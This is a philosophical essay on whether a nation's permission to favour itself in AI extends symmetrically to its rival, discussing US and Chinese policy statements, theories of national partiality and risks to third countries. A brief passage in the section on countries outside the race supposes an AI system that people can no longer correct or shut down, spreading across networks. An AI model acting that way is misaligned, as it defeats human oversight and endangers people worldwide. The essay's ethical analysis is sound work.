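# The symmetry problem in AI rivalry: if one nation may favor itself, so may its rival

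## The argument and the claims the two nations make

Many people believe that citizens and governments may put their own country first, at least to some degree. If that belief permits the United States to seek the lead in artificial intelligence (AI), it seems to permit China to do the same. But two powers that both hurry to get ahead may neglect safety and alarm each other, and both may end up worse off than if both had held back. The symmetry argument is that something must be wrong with a permission that leads two nations to this result.

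The United States and China are the obvious test case. In July 2026, the analyst Poe Zhao said that the United States had a "clear lead" in advanced chips and in the most expensive AI development, and that China was its closest competitor, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). Both governments have said publicly what they want from AI, and their statements are the best place to look for what each thinks it is permitted to do.

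### The American statements

The central American document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), released under the slogan "Winning the Race". In the preamble, President Donald Trump wrote that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He called this a national security imperative on the grounds that breakthroughs in AI could reshape the global balance of power and that America's competitors were already racing to exploit them.

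"Dominance" can mean more than one thing. On the government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, the administration says the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and collect the economic and security benefits. This commercial dominance is very different from dominance in the strict sense, which is a lead large enough to impose one's will on the other side. The literature on AI also calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The White House may want both kinds of dominance, but its published reasons support the commercial kind more directly.

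Trump has since put the aim more bluntly. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He acknowledged that some regulation might be necessary, without giving details, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

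On 19 November 2026 Trump took the same position to Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders (APEC) chaired by China's president, Xi Jinping. He said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* gives the fullest account of the speech. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for AI as a whole, as News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) points out, so his boast that Americans had invented it was about AI in general. He granted that the technology had "some bad elements", but said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it.

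### The Chinese statements

Xi set out China's position on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the official English version of the speech (*Full text*, 2026). Xi asked all countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He also said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and ought to be a symphony of international cooperation.

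Xi named no country. A *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint (2026) read the security remark as veiled criticism of the American ban on exporting the most advanced AI chips to China, and the context strongly supports that reading. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Stanford specialists described the conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of global AI development. In keeping with that aim, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Xinhua is a state outlet and the speech was diplomacy, so the text is good evidence of the position Beijing wishes to present, but it cannot show how Beijing would behave if it held the lead. The same caution applies to Trump's speeches.

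A second Chinese text, written for a different audience, appeared on 13 September 2026, the same day as Trump's remarks in Ireland. Chen Yixin, the state security minister and China's top intelligence official, published it in the magazine of the national internet regulator. In the blogger David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen describes AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He also repeats Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI, and writes that innovation is the driving force and security the baseline.

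Most of the article is about six risks Chen lists, including foreign propaganda, cyberattacks and the leaking of secrets. The fourth is monopoly. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* quotes him as saying that certain countries use their head start to block others from advanced technology "in the name of" safeguarding national security. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) connected this complaint to Xi's July speech. In the same article, Chen describes the field as a contest between great powers and objects to how the leading power conducts it.

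### A difference of aim or of wording

Washington says it leads in AI and intends to stay ahead. Beijing publicly calls for equal standing, saying that no country should put its security above another's and that no single country should dominate. The two governments may want different things, or they may want the same thing and speak differently because one of them is behind.

Several facts favor the second explanation. A runner-up has good reason to plead for equality whatever its further ambitions, since equality would improve its position. The vocabulary also varies with the audience. Xi addressed foreign delegates and Chen addressed Chinese officials, and the language of contest is much stronger in Chen's article. The Chinese text printed in Lianhe Zaobao calls AI a "main battlefield" and a new "racetrack" (a word that Chinese writers now use for almost any competitive field). For foreign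 readers, the summary at the head of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reduces this to "a key area of global technological competition". One summary is weak evidence, but this softening is what one would expect if the second explanation were right.

Bloomberg's reporters concluded in The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) that neither country wants to slow down, although Trump and Xi agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI. According to Mint, Anthropic's release of Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. A founder of one such company, Z.AI, told his staff in July that the firm would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves.

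None of this shows whether Beijing wants parity or the lead, because either aim would require it to catch up first. Chen's phrases are also ambiguous. To "retain the initiative" may mean to get ahead or to depend on nobody, and a government that cannot buy the best chips has an obvious interest in the second. Even the symphony metaphor is compatible with wanting to lead, since an orchestra has a first violin. The fairest conclusion is that both governments see a contest and neither will accept second place for long, but it is unclear whether Beijing would be content with parity.

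The difference between wanting a lead and wanting parity matters because a lead is a positional good. It consists in having more than others, so two rivals cannot both have it. Both nations can succeed if each wants only to avoid falling behind, but not if either wants to be in front.

### The terms of the argument

*Partiality* means giving some people's interests more weight because of one's relation to them. A mother is partial when she spends Saturday teaching her own son to swim, though the neighbors' children can't swim either, and few people would blame her. National partiality is the same attitude toward one's own country and compatriots.

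A reason or aim is *agent-relative* if it refers back to the person who has it. At a school spelling contest, each father hopes that his own child will win. The fathers could all say "my child should win," but they hope for incompatible things. An aim is *agent-neutral* if it is the same for everyone. The teacher wants children to learn to spell. Any father can share this aim, and any child's progress serves it.

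The statements above include both kinds of aim. "My country should stay ahead" is agent-relative, and a Chinese official who adopted Trump's sentence word for word would be working for the opposite result. Xi's demand that AI stay under human control is agent-neutral, as is Trump's remark in Shenzhen that the technology brings prosperity to people around the globe.

There can also be an agent-neutral case for an American lead. Amodei, for example, wrote in September that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, a reason that a Norwegian or a Brazilian could accept without favoring the United States. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, distinguishes two arguments for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. One is that racing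 serves the nation's own interest, and the other is that the nation's victory would be much better for everyone. The symmetry argument concerns the first, agent-relative argument, because only that one relies on a permission to favor one's own side.

Someone has a *permission* to do something if they have no duty not to do it. A passenger may take the last free seat on a train, but she has no complaint if someone else reaches it first. A *claim* is stronger because it puts a duty on someone else. If the passenger has reserved the seat, anyone sitting in it must move. Xi's remark about security could mean that no nation may give its own security extra weight, which would rule out all national partiality in AI, including China's. More plausibly, he meant that each nation may look after its own security but none has a claim that others accept less security. On that reading, Xi accepts the permission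 but denies that Washington may treat it as a claim.

*Racing* means sacrificing some safety to develop AI faster and get ahead of a rival, and *restraint* means choosing not to do so. Two couriers trying to reach the same customer first are racing if they run red lights, but only competing if they ride hard and stop at the lights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a nation races if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others, and they add that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for speed. A nation can therefore seek the lead without racing, for instance by training more engineers. Much of the argument depends on how long it can do so when its rival is close behind.

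### The four premises

With these terms the symmetry argument takes the following form.

1. A nation may favor itself in AI.
2. What holds for one nation holds for every relevantly similar nation.
3. If both nations act on the permission, both end up worse by their own aims.
4. A permission with that result is void or limited.

The first two premises together imply that China has whatever permission the United States has, provided that the two are relevantly similar. The third adds that both nations are defeated if both use the permission, and the fourth applies this result to the permission itself. The words "by their own aims" matter because they prevent an American patriot from dismissing the argument on the ground that he cares nothing for Chinese welfare, since the loss that counts for him is the American one.

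If a nation's permission to favor itself is void, the conclusion contradicts premise 1, and anyone who accepts the other three premises must give up the first. If the permission is only limited, premise 1 survives in a narrower form, in which a nation may favor itself up to some point that still has to be found. Voiding the permission would rule out public money for American laboratories because it favors Americans. Limiting it might rule out no more than skipping safety tests to release a system sooner.

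A critic can deny any one of the four premises and keep the rest. Someone who thinks officials must weigh everyone's interests equally will deny the first premise. On that view, a government never had permission to favor its own citizens, so symmetry has no permission to undermine. A less severe critic will let a government favor its own citizens in schools and hospitals, but not with a technology that endangers the citizens of other countries.

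Premise 2 rests on universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgment about one case hold for every relevantly similar case. Few people reject that requirement outright. Critics more often deny that the two nations are relevantly similar, usually because one is a democracy and the other is not. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI first.

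The third premise is partly a matter of fact. The Brazilian scholar Edemilson Paraná accepts something close to it in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in a Chinese state magazine. Paraná writes that if each side expects the other to exploit any restraint, acceleration looks rational to everyone. A critic may reply that the winner of a race would gain enough to make the risk worthwhile, at least for itself.

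Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is generally in no nation's interest, not even the likely winner's, unless the rival is certain to race anyway. If they are right, a race is bad for both nations. But then a government that favored its own people intelligently would usually hold back, and the blame for a race would fall on its miscalculation rather than its partiality.

A defender of national partiality can also accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. If every family drives to the coast on a holiday weekend, the road jams and they all arrive late, but nobody concludes that they had no right to go. They need a wider road or a toll. Two rival nations may likewise need a treaty, while each keeps its permission to favor itself. Against this, the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a morality must be revised if it defeats its own aims when everyone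 follows it. The traffic jam also takes only an afternoon, mostly from the families who caused it, whereas a race in AI could also harm people in countries that never entered it.

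## How far a permission to favor one's own country reaches

A government can appeal to a permission to favor its own country when it builds clinics at home before paying for clinics abroad, or when it skips safety tests to release an AI system before a rival does. Whether the permission covers both acts depends on why a nation may favor itself. Philosophers have offered several reasons, and each supports some kinds of favoritism much better than others.

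### Shared history

Almost everyone accepts that a father may care more for his own daughter than for a stranger's, and condemns an employer who prefers applicants of his own race. In *The Justification of National Partiality*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (1997) asks which of these preferences national partiality resembles more. His answer depends on what people have done together. A husband and wife who have raised children and nursed each other through illness have a history that gives each a reason to care specially for the other. People do not share such a history merely by belonging to the same race, but citizens of a nation do to some degree, because they and their predecessors built schools, courts and hospitals together.

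Shared history justifies favoring one's compatriots better than national character does. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, Jeff McMahan argues that the virtues nationalists often praise in their people are at best statistical, since plenty of compatriots lack them and plenty of foreigners have them. If Canadians deserved extra care because they were honest, a Dane would have as much reason to favor them as a Canadian has. That reason would be agent-neutral, meaning it applies to everyone, but national partiality needs an agent-relative reason, one that depends on a person's own ties to the nation. A shared history can supply one because it belongs to the people who took part in it.

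The comparison with families is the weak point. Brighouse and Swift point out in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots* that fellow nationals do not love each other and that most have never met. Their more serious objection is that even when a valuable relationship needs some favoritism to survive, the favoritism may be wrong if other people lack what they need to stay alive. The British might say that their National Health Service is a national project, and that this gives them a reason to pay for one another's care. That is a real reason, but it does not determine how much of the money should go instead to people abroad who have no doctor at all.

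### Reciprocity among citizens

Reciprocity is a more practical ground for favoring compatriots. Fellow citizens pay for one another's roads, police and pensions, and on this view they owe one another more than they owe outsiders. McMahan accepts this argument and adds one from gratitude. A nation gives its members a language, institutions and a culture, and they owe it support in return, much as children owe something even to unremarkable parents. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that national communities make common projects such as democracy and social justice possible, and that they could not work as communities if their members had no special duties to one another.

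In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the political theorist Robert Goodin objects that countries do not treat people according to what they contribute. Foreign workers may pay taxes for twenty years without gaining the rights of citizens. A citizen born with a severe disability may receive far more than he can give back, and no decent government would expel him for it. If mutual benefit were the basis of special duties, the foreign worker would have the stronger claim.

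McMahan's appeal to gratitude answers half of this objection. Someone who owes a debt to the nation as a whole can repay it by caring for any of its members, including those who contribute nothing. But the foreign worker and contributors who live abroad remain a problem. Language models, for example, learn from text that people in many countries wrote, so reciprocity would give those people some claim on the proceeds. *Reasonable impartiality and priority for compatriots* similarly criticizes liberal nationalists for tending to forget the contracts and debts of reparation that cross borders.

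### States as assigned protectors

Goodin starts from duties that everyone has toward everyone. If every bather on a crowded beach rushed in to save a drowning swimmer, they would get in one another's way and several might drown, so the town appoints a lifeguard. Everyone had the duty to rescue, and the appointment only settles who will carry it out. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for the same reason. In Goodin's view, national borders divide responsibility in the same way. Each government looks after its own citizens, and if every person has a competent government, nobody goes without protection.

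The aim behind this arrangement is agent-neutral. Everyone should be protected, and a Chilean official favors Chileans because this is the best way to achieve that. The favoritism therefore loses its justification wherever the arrangement works badly. Other bathers should step in if the lifeguard is plainly incompetent. Richer states should help a state that is too poor to look after its people. A refugee whom no state protects is the responsibility of all states. Goodin thinks the world's present division of responsibility is so imperfect that giving priority to compatriots is often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong.

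McMahan replies that no parents believe they look after their own children for the sake of administrative efficiency, or that their duty would lapse if some other arrangement served children in general better. This objection is strong against a theory of parenthood but weaker against a theory of government, since a Norwegian health minister acquires her special duty to Norwegians by appointment and gives it up when she leaves office. Goodin's account probably does leave something out about a private citizen's attachment to Norway.

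### Priority, advantage and dominance

A permission to favor one's own country might cover three aims. *Priority* means spending more on compatriots than on foreigners, for example by paying for AI tutors in one's own schools. *Advantage* means getting ahead of a rival, either by moving faster or by slowing the rival down, as the United States does when it keeps the best chips from China. *Dominance*, as before, means a lead large enough to impose one's will.

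A country can give its own citizens priority without making anyone else worse off. Denmark can give every pupil a tutor without leaving any Swedish pupil worse taught. But a country has an advantage only if another is behind, and dominance gives a government power over people who are not its citizens. A reason for priority is therefore not automatically a reason for advantage, let alone dominance. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues more generally that some relationships, including shared nationality, give reasons for partiality only in certain contexts or with certain goods. A surgeon may have reason to cover a colleague's night shift because they work together, but that gives her no reason to move him up the waiting list for a kidney.

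A shared history mainly supports giving priority to one's own country, since people who built a health service together have reason to keep it going. It may also explain why citizens want their country's science to excel, but a country can keep what its people have built without being ahead of others. McMahan compares nations to families, which were once clans and dynasties that held territory and sought to expand. Families in Western countries no longer compete for power, yet their members are still intensely loyal to one another, and nations might change in the same way. McMahan admits that national pride may depend on comparison with other nations. That would explain why people want their country to lead, but it would not show that it may lead at others' expense.

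The argument from reciprocity goes further. Citizens pay taxes for their common defense, so the state owes them protection. If falling behind in AI would leave a country open to attack, its government has a duty to keep up, and perhaps to get ahead. The size of the lead this justifies depends on what safety requires, and parity might be enough. Reciprocity could justify dominance only if nothing less would keep the citizens safe. Even then, the people living under that dominance would bear its burdens without sharing in the benefit.

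The best defense of rivalry is Goodin's idea that each government is assigned to protect its own people. He notes that lawyers may press their clients' cases as hard as they can, provided that everyone has a lawyer. A government could likewise seek an advantage over another in a trade negotiation, within rules that are fair to both (a condition that the philosopher Thomas Pogge also puts on national partiality). This defense does not extend to dominance, because if the United States could impose its will on China, the Chinese government could no longer protect its own people, and the arrangement is meant to give everyone a protector.

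The dominant state might offer to protect them itself. Goodin considers a similar idea, in which a poor country volunteers to become a colony of a rich one. His theory would allow this only if the colony's citizens had no strong interest in governing themselves and the rich country looked after them instead of exploiting them. He suspects that people who find the idea absurd doubt one of those conditions. Such doubts would be at least as reasonable if the poor country had not volunteered.

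Premise 1 is therefore much easier to defend for priority than for advantage, and it gives almost no support to dominance. The White House's declared aim of global technological dominance needs another justification, unless the phrase means only commercial success.

### Withholding help and causing harm

Advantage is harder to judge because a government can pursue it by harmless or dangerous means. Goodin shows that international law often lets a government treat its own citizens worse than foreigners, though many people assume it owes its citizens better treatment in every respect. A government may dam a river that lies wholly within its borders, even if this harms its own citizens downstream, but not one that flows into another country. It may let a factory pollute its citizens' air, but may not let the fumes drift across the border. It may conscript its own citizens, but generally not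 the foreigners who live among them.

Goodin treats these rules as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. That is questionable, because lawyers and diplomats had their own reasons for writing them. But it makes sense that citizens may have to bear burdens that foreigners should not, because only citizens share in the benefits.

McMahan finds the same limit inside the family. A parent may buy his own child an expensive gift even if the money would do more good elsewhere, and he may save his own child from drowning rather than two strangers. But he may not kill a stranger's child for its organs, even to save two children of his own. McMahan thinks the limit is stricter still for compatriots, because the tie between them is weaker. Miller, who defends partiality toward compatriots, also requires strict impartiality here, so even large gains to compatriots cannot justify violating outsiders'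 basic rights.

Two versions of one example make the distinction clearer. In the first, a government buys vaccine during a pandemic and keeps it for its own citizens. Foreigners go without, but they would have faced the disease anyway. This is priority, and it is sometimes defensible. Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Crisis Nationalism* that it becomes doubtful if it denies other countries an equivalent chance to get life-saving goods, worsens existing injustice or depends on an unfair advantage. They judge that hoarding during the COVID-19 pandemic went too far. They cite a coalition of charities, which estimated that rich countries, with 14 percent of the world's population, had secured 53 percent of the most promising vaccines. A government that had bought only enough for its own nurses would have a much better case.

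Now suppose that the same government tells a laboratory to skip some containment checks so that the vaccine will arrive a month sooner, which would save 2,000 citizens. But there is one chance in a thousand that the virus escapes and kills five million people abroad, an expected loss of 5,000 lives. A government that counted everyone equally would refuse the risk, but one that counted each citizen as three foreigners would take it, because it would count the 2,000 citizens as 6,000 foreigners.

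When a government hands out vaccine, giving its own citizens extra weight affects only who gets help first. If it gave them the same extra weight when deciding whether to do dangerous laboratory research, it could justify exposing foreigners to a danger they would otherwise never have faced, and with enough extra weight it could justify almost anything. A plausible permission to favor one's own country must therefore remove all or nearly all of the extra weight when the government itself creates the danger.

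The line between the two versions is not perfectly sharp. In 2020 the United States bought up three months of the global supply of remdesivir, an antiviral drug. This went beyond declining to help other countries, because it left them without a medicine they might have bought. The laboratory case also differs from McMahan's organ case. The parent who kills for organs intends the death and needs it, but nobody wants the virus to escape, and it probably won't. So the prohibition on killing for organs cannot settle how much risk a government may impose on outsiders.

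### Countries outside the race

A hurried AI program is more like the hurried laboratory than the hoarded vaccine. The relevant danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. A system that spread through computer networks would not stop at the border of the country that built it. Uruguay has no part in the contest between the United States and China, but it would face the consequences along with everyone else.

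Countries outside the rivalry may well gain from AI, but racing to build it adds little to those gains, except that a new medicine might arrive somewhat earlier. It also matters little to a Uruguayan farmer whether the first system of its kind is American or Chinese, though it may matter a good deal more in Japan, which relies on an American alliance. Most of these countries gain little or nothing from the race, yet it exposes them to the same danger as the two rivals.

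Reciprocity gives outsiders a complaint that the rivals' own citizens lack. An American harmed by an American AI accident at least belonged to the society that took the risk and would have shared in its success, but a Uruguayan harmed by the same accident did not belong to it. The principle that forbids a government from sending factory fumes across a border seems to apply fully to her.

Goodin's account gives her a second complaint. Her government is supposed to protect her, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, so she has no effective protector against this danger. Goodin was thinking mainly of refugees when he wrote that people without a protector are the responsibility of all states, so applying the idea to Uruguayans stretches it. But his wording also covers people whose assigned protector cannot do the job. He holds that no state may press its own citizens' claims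 strongly to the disadvantage of such people. He also says that bathers who want to swim without watching for drowning strangers must first appoint a lifeguard. By that reasoning, Washington and Beijing owe third countries some protection before they may pursue their own interests freely. An international inspectorate with access to the laboratories would be one form of protection.

### The risks that states already impose

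A defender of rapid AI development can reply that every state imposes some risk on outsiders. Airliners crash in other countries, travelers carry influenza abroad, and some nuclear reactors stand near borders. A rule against all such risk would ground every aircraft. If these ordinary risks are acceptable, a hurried AI program may be acceptable for the same reasons.

One of those reasons is that countries usually impose ordinary risks on each other. French aircraft fly over Switzerland and Swiss aircraft fly over France, and both peoples benefit from allowing it. But the danger from the most advanced AI runs mostly in one direction, from two countries to nearly two hundred others.

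Compensation can also make a risk acceptable. In the 1980s, American law limited the liability of nuclear reactor operators to $560 million. Goodin notes that if a reactor near Detroit had partly melted down and contaminated Canada, international law would not have recognized this limit on damages owed to Canadians. A country may run a reactor near a border if it promises to pay the full cost of an accident. No government could make that promise about losing control of AI, because in the worst case nobody would be left to pay or be compensated.

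Getting outsiders' consent would answer their complaint most directly. They could agree to a level of risk through an international body with the power to set limits, and some would probably accept considerable risk in return for a share of the benefits. But Trump's rejection of any global regulation, whatever its merits, rules out the most obvious way to ask them.

The size of the risk also matters. Formal models of AI races assume some probability of disaster, but nobody has been able to measure one, and a probability that would be tolerable for a train crash may be intolerable for a loss that no country could undo. Precautions are easier to judge. An airline that services its engines properly still imposes some risk on the people below, but they have little ground for complaint. If it skips the servicing to beat a competitor's timetable, they have very good grounds. Third countries might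 therefore have to accept the risk that remains when a nation develops AI carefully, and still object to whatever risk the race adds.

The legal rules that Goodin describes allow exceptions in emergencies. Britain may not normally requisition a Dutch ship in British waters to supply its troops, but it may in an extreme emergency. Either AI rival might claim such an exception if it feared being overtaken. But taking a ship and paying the owner is a much smaller wrong than endangering the owner's country, and a contest that lasts for years is hard to call an emergency.

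The government's haste can add to the danger even if, as it might also argue, its rival will take the same risk whatever it does. If each hurried laboratory had an independent one percent chance of losing control, a second laboratory would raise the risk to outsiders from one percent to almost two. The second laboratory's haste would add nothing only if all the danger came from whichever system was finished first. In that case a government could argue that its own system would be the safer one to have first. This may be true, but the argument is agent-neutral, so it needs no permission to favor one's own people.

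## Whether what one nation may do, every nation may do

Suppose the United States may give its own citizens priority in AI, and may perhaps seek some advantage over its rivals. Under Premise 2, China has the same permission. The premise rests on universalizability, the requirement to judge like cases alike. If a teacher takes marks off one late essay, she must take marks off any other that is equally late, unless she can point to a difference that matters. A doctor's note would be such a difference, but the fact that Emma wrote the essay would not.

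Universalizability is a weaker requirement than people often suppose. It does not settle whether the teacher should punish lateness or forgive it, and it does not require anyone to care about all people equally. Even ethical egoism meets the requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002). Ethical egoism is the doctrine that a person morally ought to do whatever best serves his own interest, and it applies in the same way to everyone in the same situation. A permission to favor one's own country can also meet the requirement, as long as every country's citizens have it.

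### Reasons that travel

Universalizability does rule out the bare reason "because it is us." The encyclopedia's example is someone who thinks he ought to promote the welfare of blue-eyed people only. If we ask him why, he can only repeat that they have blue eyes, which explains nothing. But if he defends a decision by saying it will make him better off, few people would ask why that matters, so the distinction between himself and others seems not to need the same defense.

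Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to take up the point of view of one's own country. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, thought that a person could reasonably take up either their own point of view or an entirely impartial one, but that the point of view of a family or a country was arbitrary. An encyclopedia author doubts that a group's point of view is any worse than the other two, since a person is a member of groups as well as an individual. Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, objects to egoism itself on the ground that no fact about oneself justifies leaving other people out of one's ultimate aims. Most defenders of national partiality can accept Kraut's point, because they want to give foreigners less weight rather than none.

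Defenders of national partiality can also give reasons that do not depend on a point of view. Shared history, reciprocity and each government's responsibility for its own people apply to China as much as to the United States. Chinese taxpayers paid for China's railways, and if Beijing did not look after the people of Chengdu, Washington certainly would not. An American who relies on any of these reasons must accept that the Chinese have the same reason. This supports premise 2 better than universalizability alone, because it shows that the two countries are alike in the respects that were supposed to justify the permission to favor one's own nation.

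An exceptionalist might propose a general rule that happens to favor one country. "Any nation that has put people on the Moon may seek the lead" doesn't name a country, but only the United States satisfies it. Because a moon landing has nothing to do with why a nation may favor itself, the rule in effect just names the United States. Critics of premise 2 usually rely on more serious differences, above all in how the two countries are governed.

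### Patriots on both sides

Imagine two Americans, Ruth and Carl, who both want the United States to lead in AI. Ruth thinks people everywhere may put their own country first, so a Chinese engineer who wants China to lead is only doing what she does. Carl thinks only America deserves this loyalty. Trump took Ruth's side in September 2017, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would always put America first and that other leaders should put their own countries first too.

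Carl owes us an explanation, and without one he is no better off than the admirer of blue eyes. He will probably say that America deserves his devotion because it stands for freedom. In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes earlier versions of this thought. During the First World War, the sociologist Max Weber claimed that Germany deserved support because its cause was that of *Kultur*, and his French counterpart Émile Durkheim made the same claim for France and civilization. MacIntyre denies that this attitude is patriotism, because it is primarily devotion to an ideal, and the ideal gives a foreigner as much reason to back the country as it gives a citizen.

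Carl has therefore replaced an agent-relative reason with an agent-neutral one, to which the symmetry argument does not apply. But he must now back whichever country serves freedom best, even if it is not his own. MacIntyre thinks Americans are especially likely to overlook this. Their schools taught immigrants that the customs of their new country were universal morality, and in MacIntyre's view this combined two incompatible moralities.

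Ruth is a patriot in MacIntyre's sense. She admires her country's achievements partly because they are her country's, and she would not value identical achievements in the same way if they were Portugal's. MacIntyre writes that this kind of patriotism requires me to show "peculiar devotion to my nation and you to yours," so it is symmetrical from the start.

MacIntyre acknowledges that patriotism can lead to conflict when two communities need exclusive use of the same land or fossil fuels to survive and grow into nations. Impersonal morality would require dividing the resource in a way that counts everyone in both communities equally. Patriotism instead requires each side to press its own community's interests and to be willing to go to war if the community's survival is at stake, and sometimes perhaps when only its large interests are. Some people avoid this result by limiting patriotism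 to what impartial morality permits. MacIntyre reports the critics' reply that such patriotism gives way just when it would make a difference.

He does not recommend the stronger kind, and his lecture leaves the dispute unsettled. He grants the liberal charge that patriotism is a permanent source of moral danger, since a patriot may have to work for a national success that is bad for mankind. He thinks liberal morality is dangerous too, because it exposes every social tie to criticism that may dissolve it. Birondo's *Patriotism and Character* calls MacIntyre's account extreme and defends a milder one modeled on Aristotle's idea of friendship. The comparison suits Ruth, who can be devoted to her friend without thinking that strangers should prefer him to their own friends.

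Even MacIntyre's patriot does not have to support whatever the government does. Her unconditional loyalty is to the nation as a project that links its past to its future, and a government earns her support only by serving that project. MacIntyre's example is Adam von Trott, a German patriot who worked against Hitler from inside Germany and was executed by the regime in 1944. An American who believed that racing to build AI would ruin her country could oppose the race out of patriotism.

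### The quarrel over egoism

Ruth's position still looks awkward. She holds that the United States and China are each permitted to try to get ahead of the other, although they cannot both succeed. In the 1950s and afterwards, moral philosophers argued over the same problem in egoism. Egoism is far harder to believe than national partiality, but its critics attacked the feature the two views share, that everyone is to look after his own.

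In 1957 the philosopher Brian Medlin argued that anyone who recommends egoism to everybody is inconsistent. *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (Hauptli, 2013) quotes the argument at length. Medlin held that to state an ultimate moral principle is to express one's own desires and to try to induce similar ones in others. Suppose an egoist tells Tom, Dick and Harry that each person should look after himself alone. On Medlin's view, he expresses a wish to come out on top himself and indifference to Tom, but also a wish that Tom come out on top and indifference to himself, and likewise for Dick and Harry. Nobody could act on such conflicting wishes. Medlin called them inconsistent rather than contradictory, because wishes are neither true nor false. By the same reasoning, Ruth wants America and China each to beat the other.

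Medlin left the egoist two possible positions. An egoist may look after himself and offer no view about what others should do. If a nation did the same, the symmetry argument would not apply to it, since it would not be claiming a permission. But it would also have no answer for a Uruguayan who asked why she should bear the risk. Alternatively, an egoist may recommend self-interest to everyone because he thinks everyone will be better off that way, in which case he is aiming at the general good. Goodin's account of states as assigned protectors is the national version of this second position.

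John Hospers replied to Medlin in 1961 that the egoist need not hope that each of his listeners comes out on top, which is impossible. He can hope that each of them tries, as a spectator who wants a good match might. This removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't describe Ruth very well because, unlike the spectator, she would be delighted if the Chinese didn't try at all.

Jesse Kalin's reply fits Ruth better. A chess player can see that his opponent ought to move the bishop and put him in check, but he doesn't want the opponent to make the move and won't point it out. He is judging what the opponent has good reason to do, given that the opponent is trying to win. In the same way, Ruth can judge that China is justified in seeking the lead and still hope that it fails.

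Medlin could object that moral judgments, unlike chess advice, express wishes about how people behave. If "China may seek the lead" means something like "let China seek the lead," then Ruth's wishes conflict. If it means that China would break no duty by doing so, they don't. Kalin defined egoism in the second way. According to *Weak Universal Egoism as a Non-ethical System* (2020), he meant that each person is rationally justified in pursuing his own interest, and he denied that this makes it good or desirable for everyone to do so. His reading seems right for permissions at least, since most people think a neighbor may paint his house purple, though few want him to.

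Separating judgment from wish leaves open which outcome is better overall. If two egoists both want the last seat at a hockey game, egoism implies that each should take it, but it does not rank the possible outcomes from a neutral standpoint. Similarly, national partiality can give an American a reason to prefer an American lead and a Chinese citizen a reason to prefer a Chinese one, but it gives neither of them, nor anyone in Uruguay, a way to judge which would be better for the world. Answering that question requires an agent-neutral argument.

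### When duties collide

A critic may say that duties are harder to extend to every nation than permissions. Governments often describe protecting their citizens as a duty, and if the United States and China each had a duty to get ahead of the other, morality would seem to demand the impossible, since they could not both succeed. Richmond Campbell raised this objection to egoism in 1972. He thought it self-evident that if two people each ought to do something in a given situation, it must be logically possible for both to do it. Egoism violates this rule whenever one person's best course is to do something and another's is to stop him.

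Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, answers with an example. If Mel climbs to a mountain's peak, his mother will give two million dollars to charity. If Nell prevents the climb by taking essential gear from his backpack, Mel's father, who worries about his safety, will give thirty million. Nell isn't going to interfere, and Mel knows it. Mel's best course is to climb, because the larger gift depends on Nell and he can't bring it about by staying home. Nell's best course is to stop him. So Mel ought to climb and Nell ought to stop him, though they can't both succeed.

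Tilley points out that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would reach the same verdicts about Mel and Nell as an egoist. Campbell's principle would therefore refute utilitarianism along with egoism, which makes the principle much harder to believe than it first appears. Different people's duties can conflict without contradiction.

The story does not fit two AI rivals exactly, because Mel can count on Nell to do nothing, whereas the United States and China each expect the other to try hard. If only one can win, neither knows that it can win. At most, both governments could have a duty to try, and those two duties are compatible.

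### What Ruth can and cannot say to China

Ruth can accept that China may favor itself without hoping that it succeeds or helping it. She can vote for more spending on American laboratories and turn down a job with a Chinese one. She also doesn't have to think the two countries equally admirable, just as a mother can accept that other mothers may favor their sons without thinking all the boys equally clever.

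She gives up the right to condemn the Chinese for what she approves of at home. The same standard applies to methods, so if a Chinese company would do wrong by skipping safety tests to release a system early, an American company would too. She also has no complaint against China merely for trying to get ahead, which follows from the difference between a permission and a claim.

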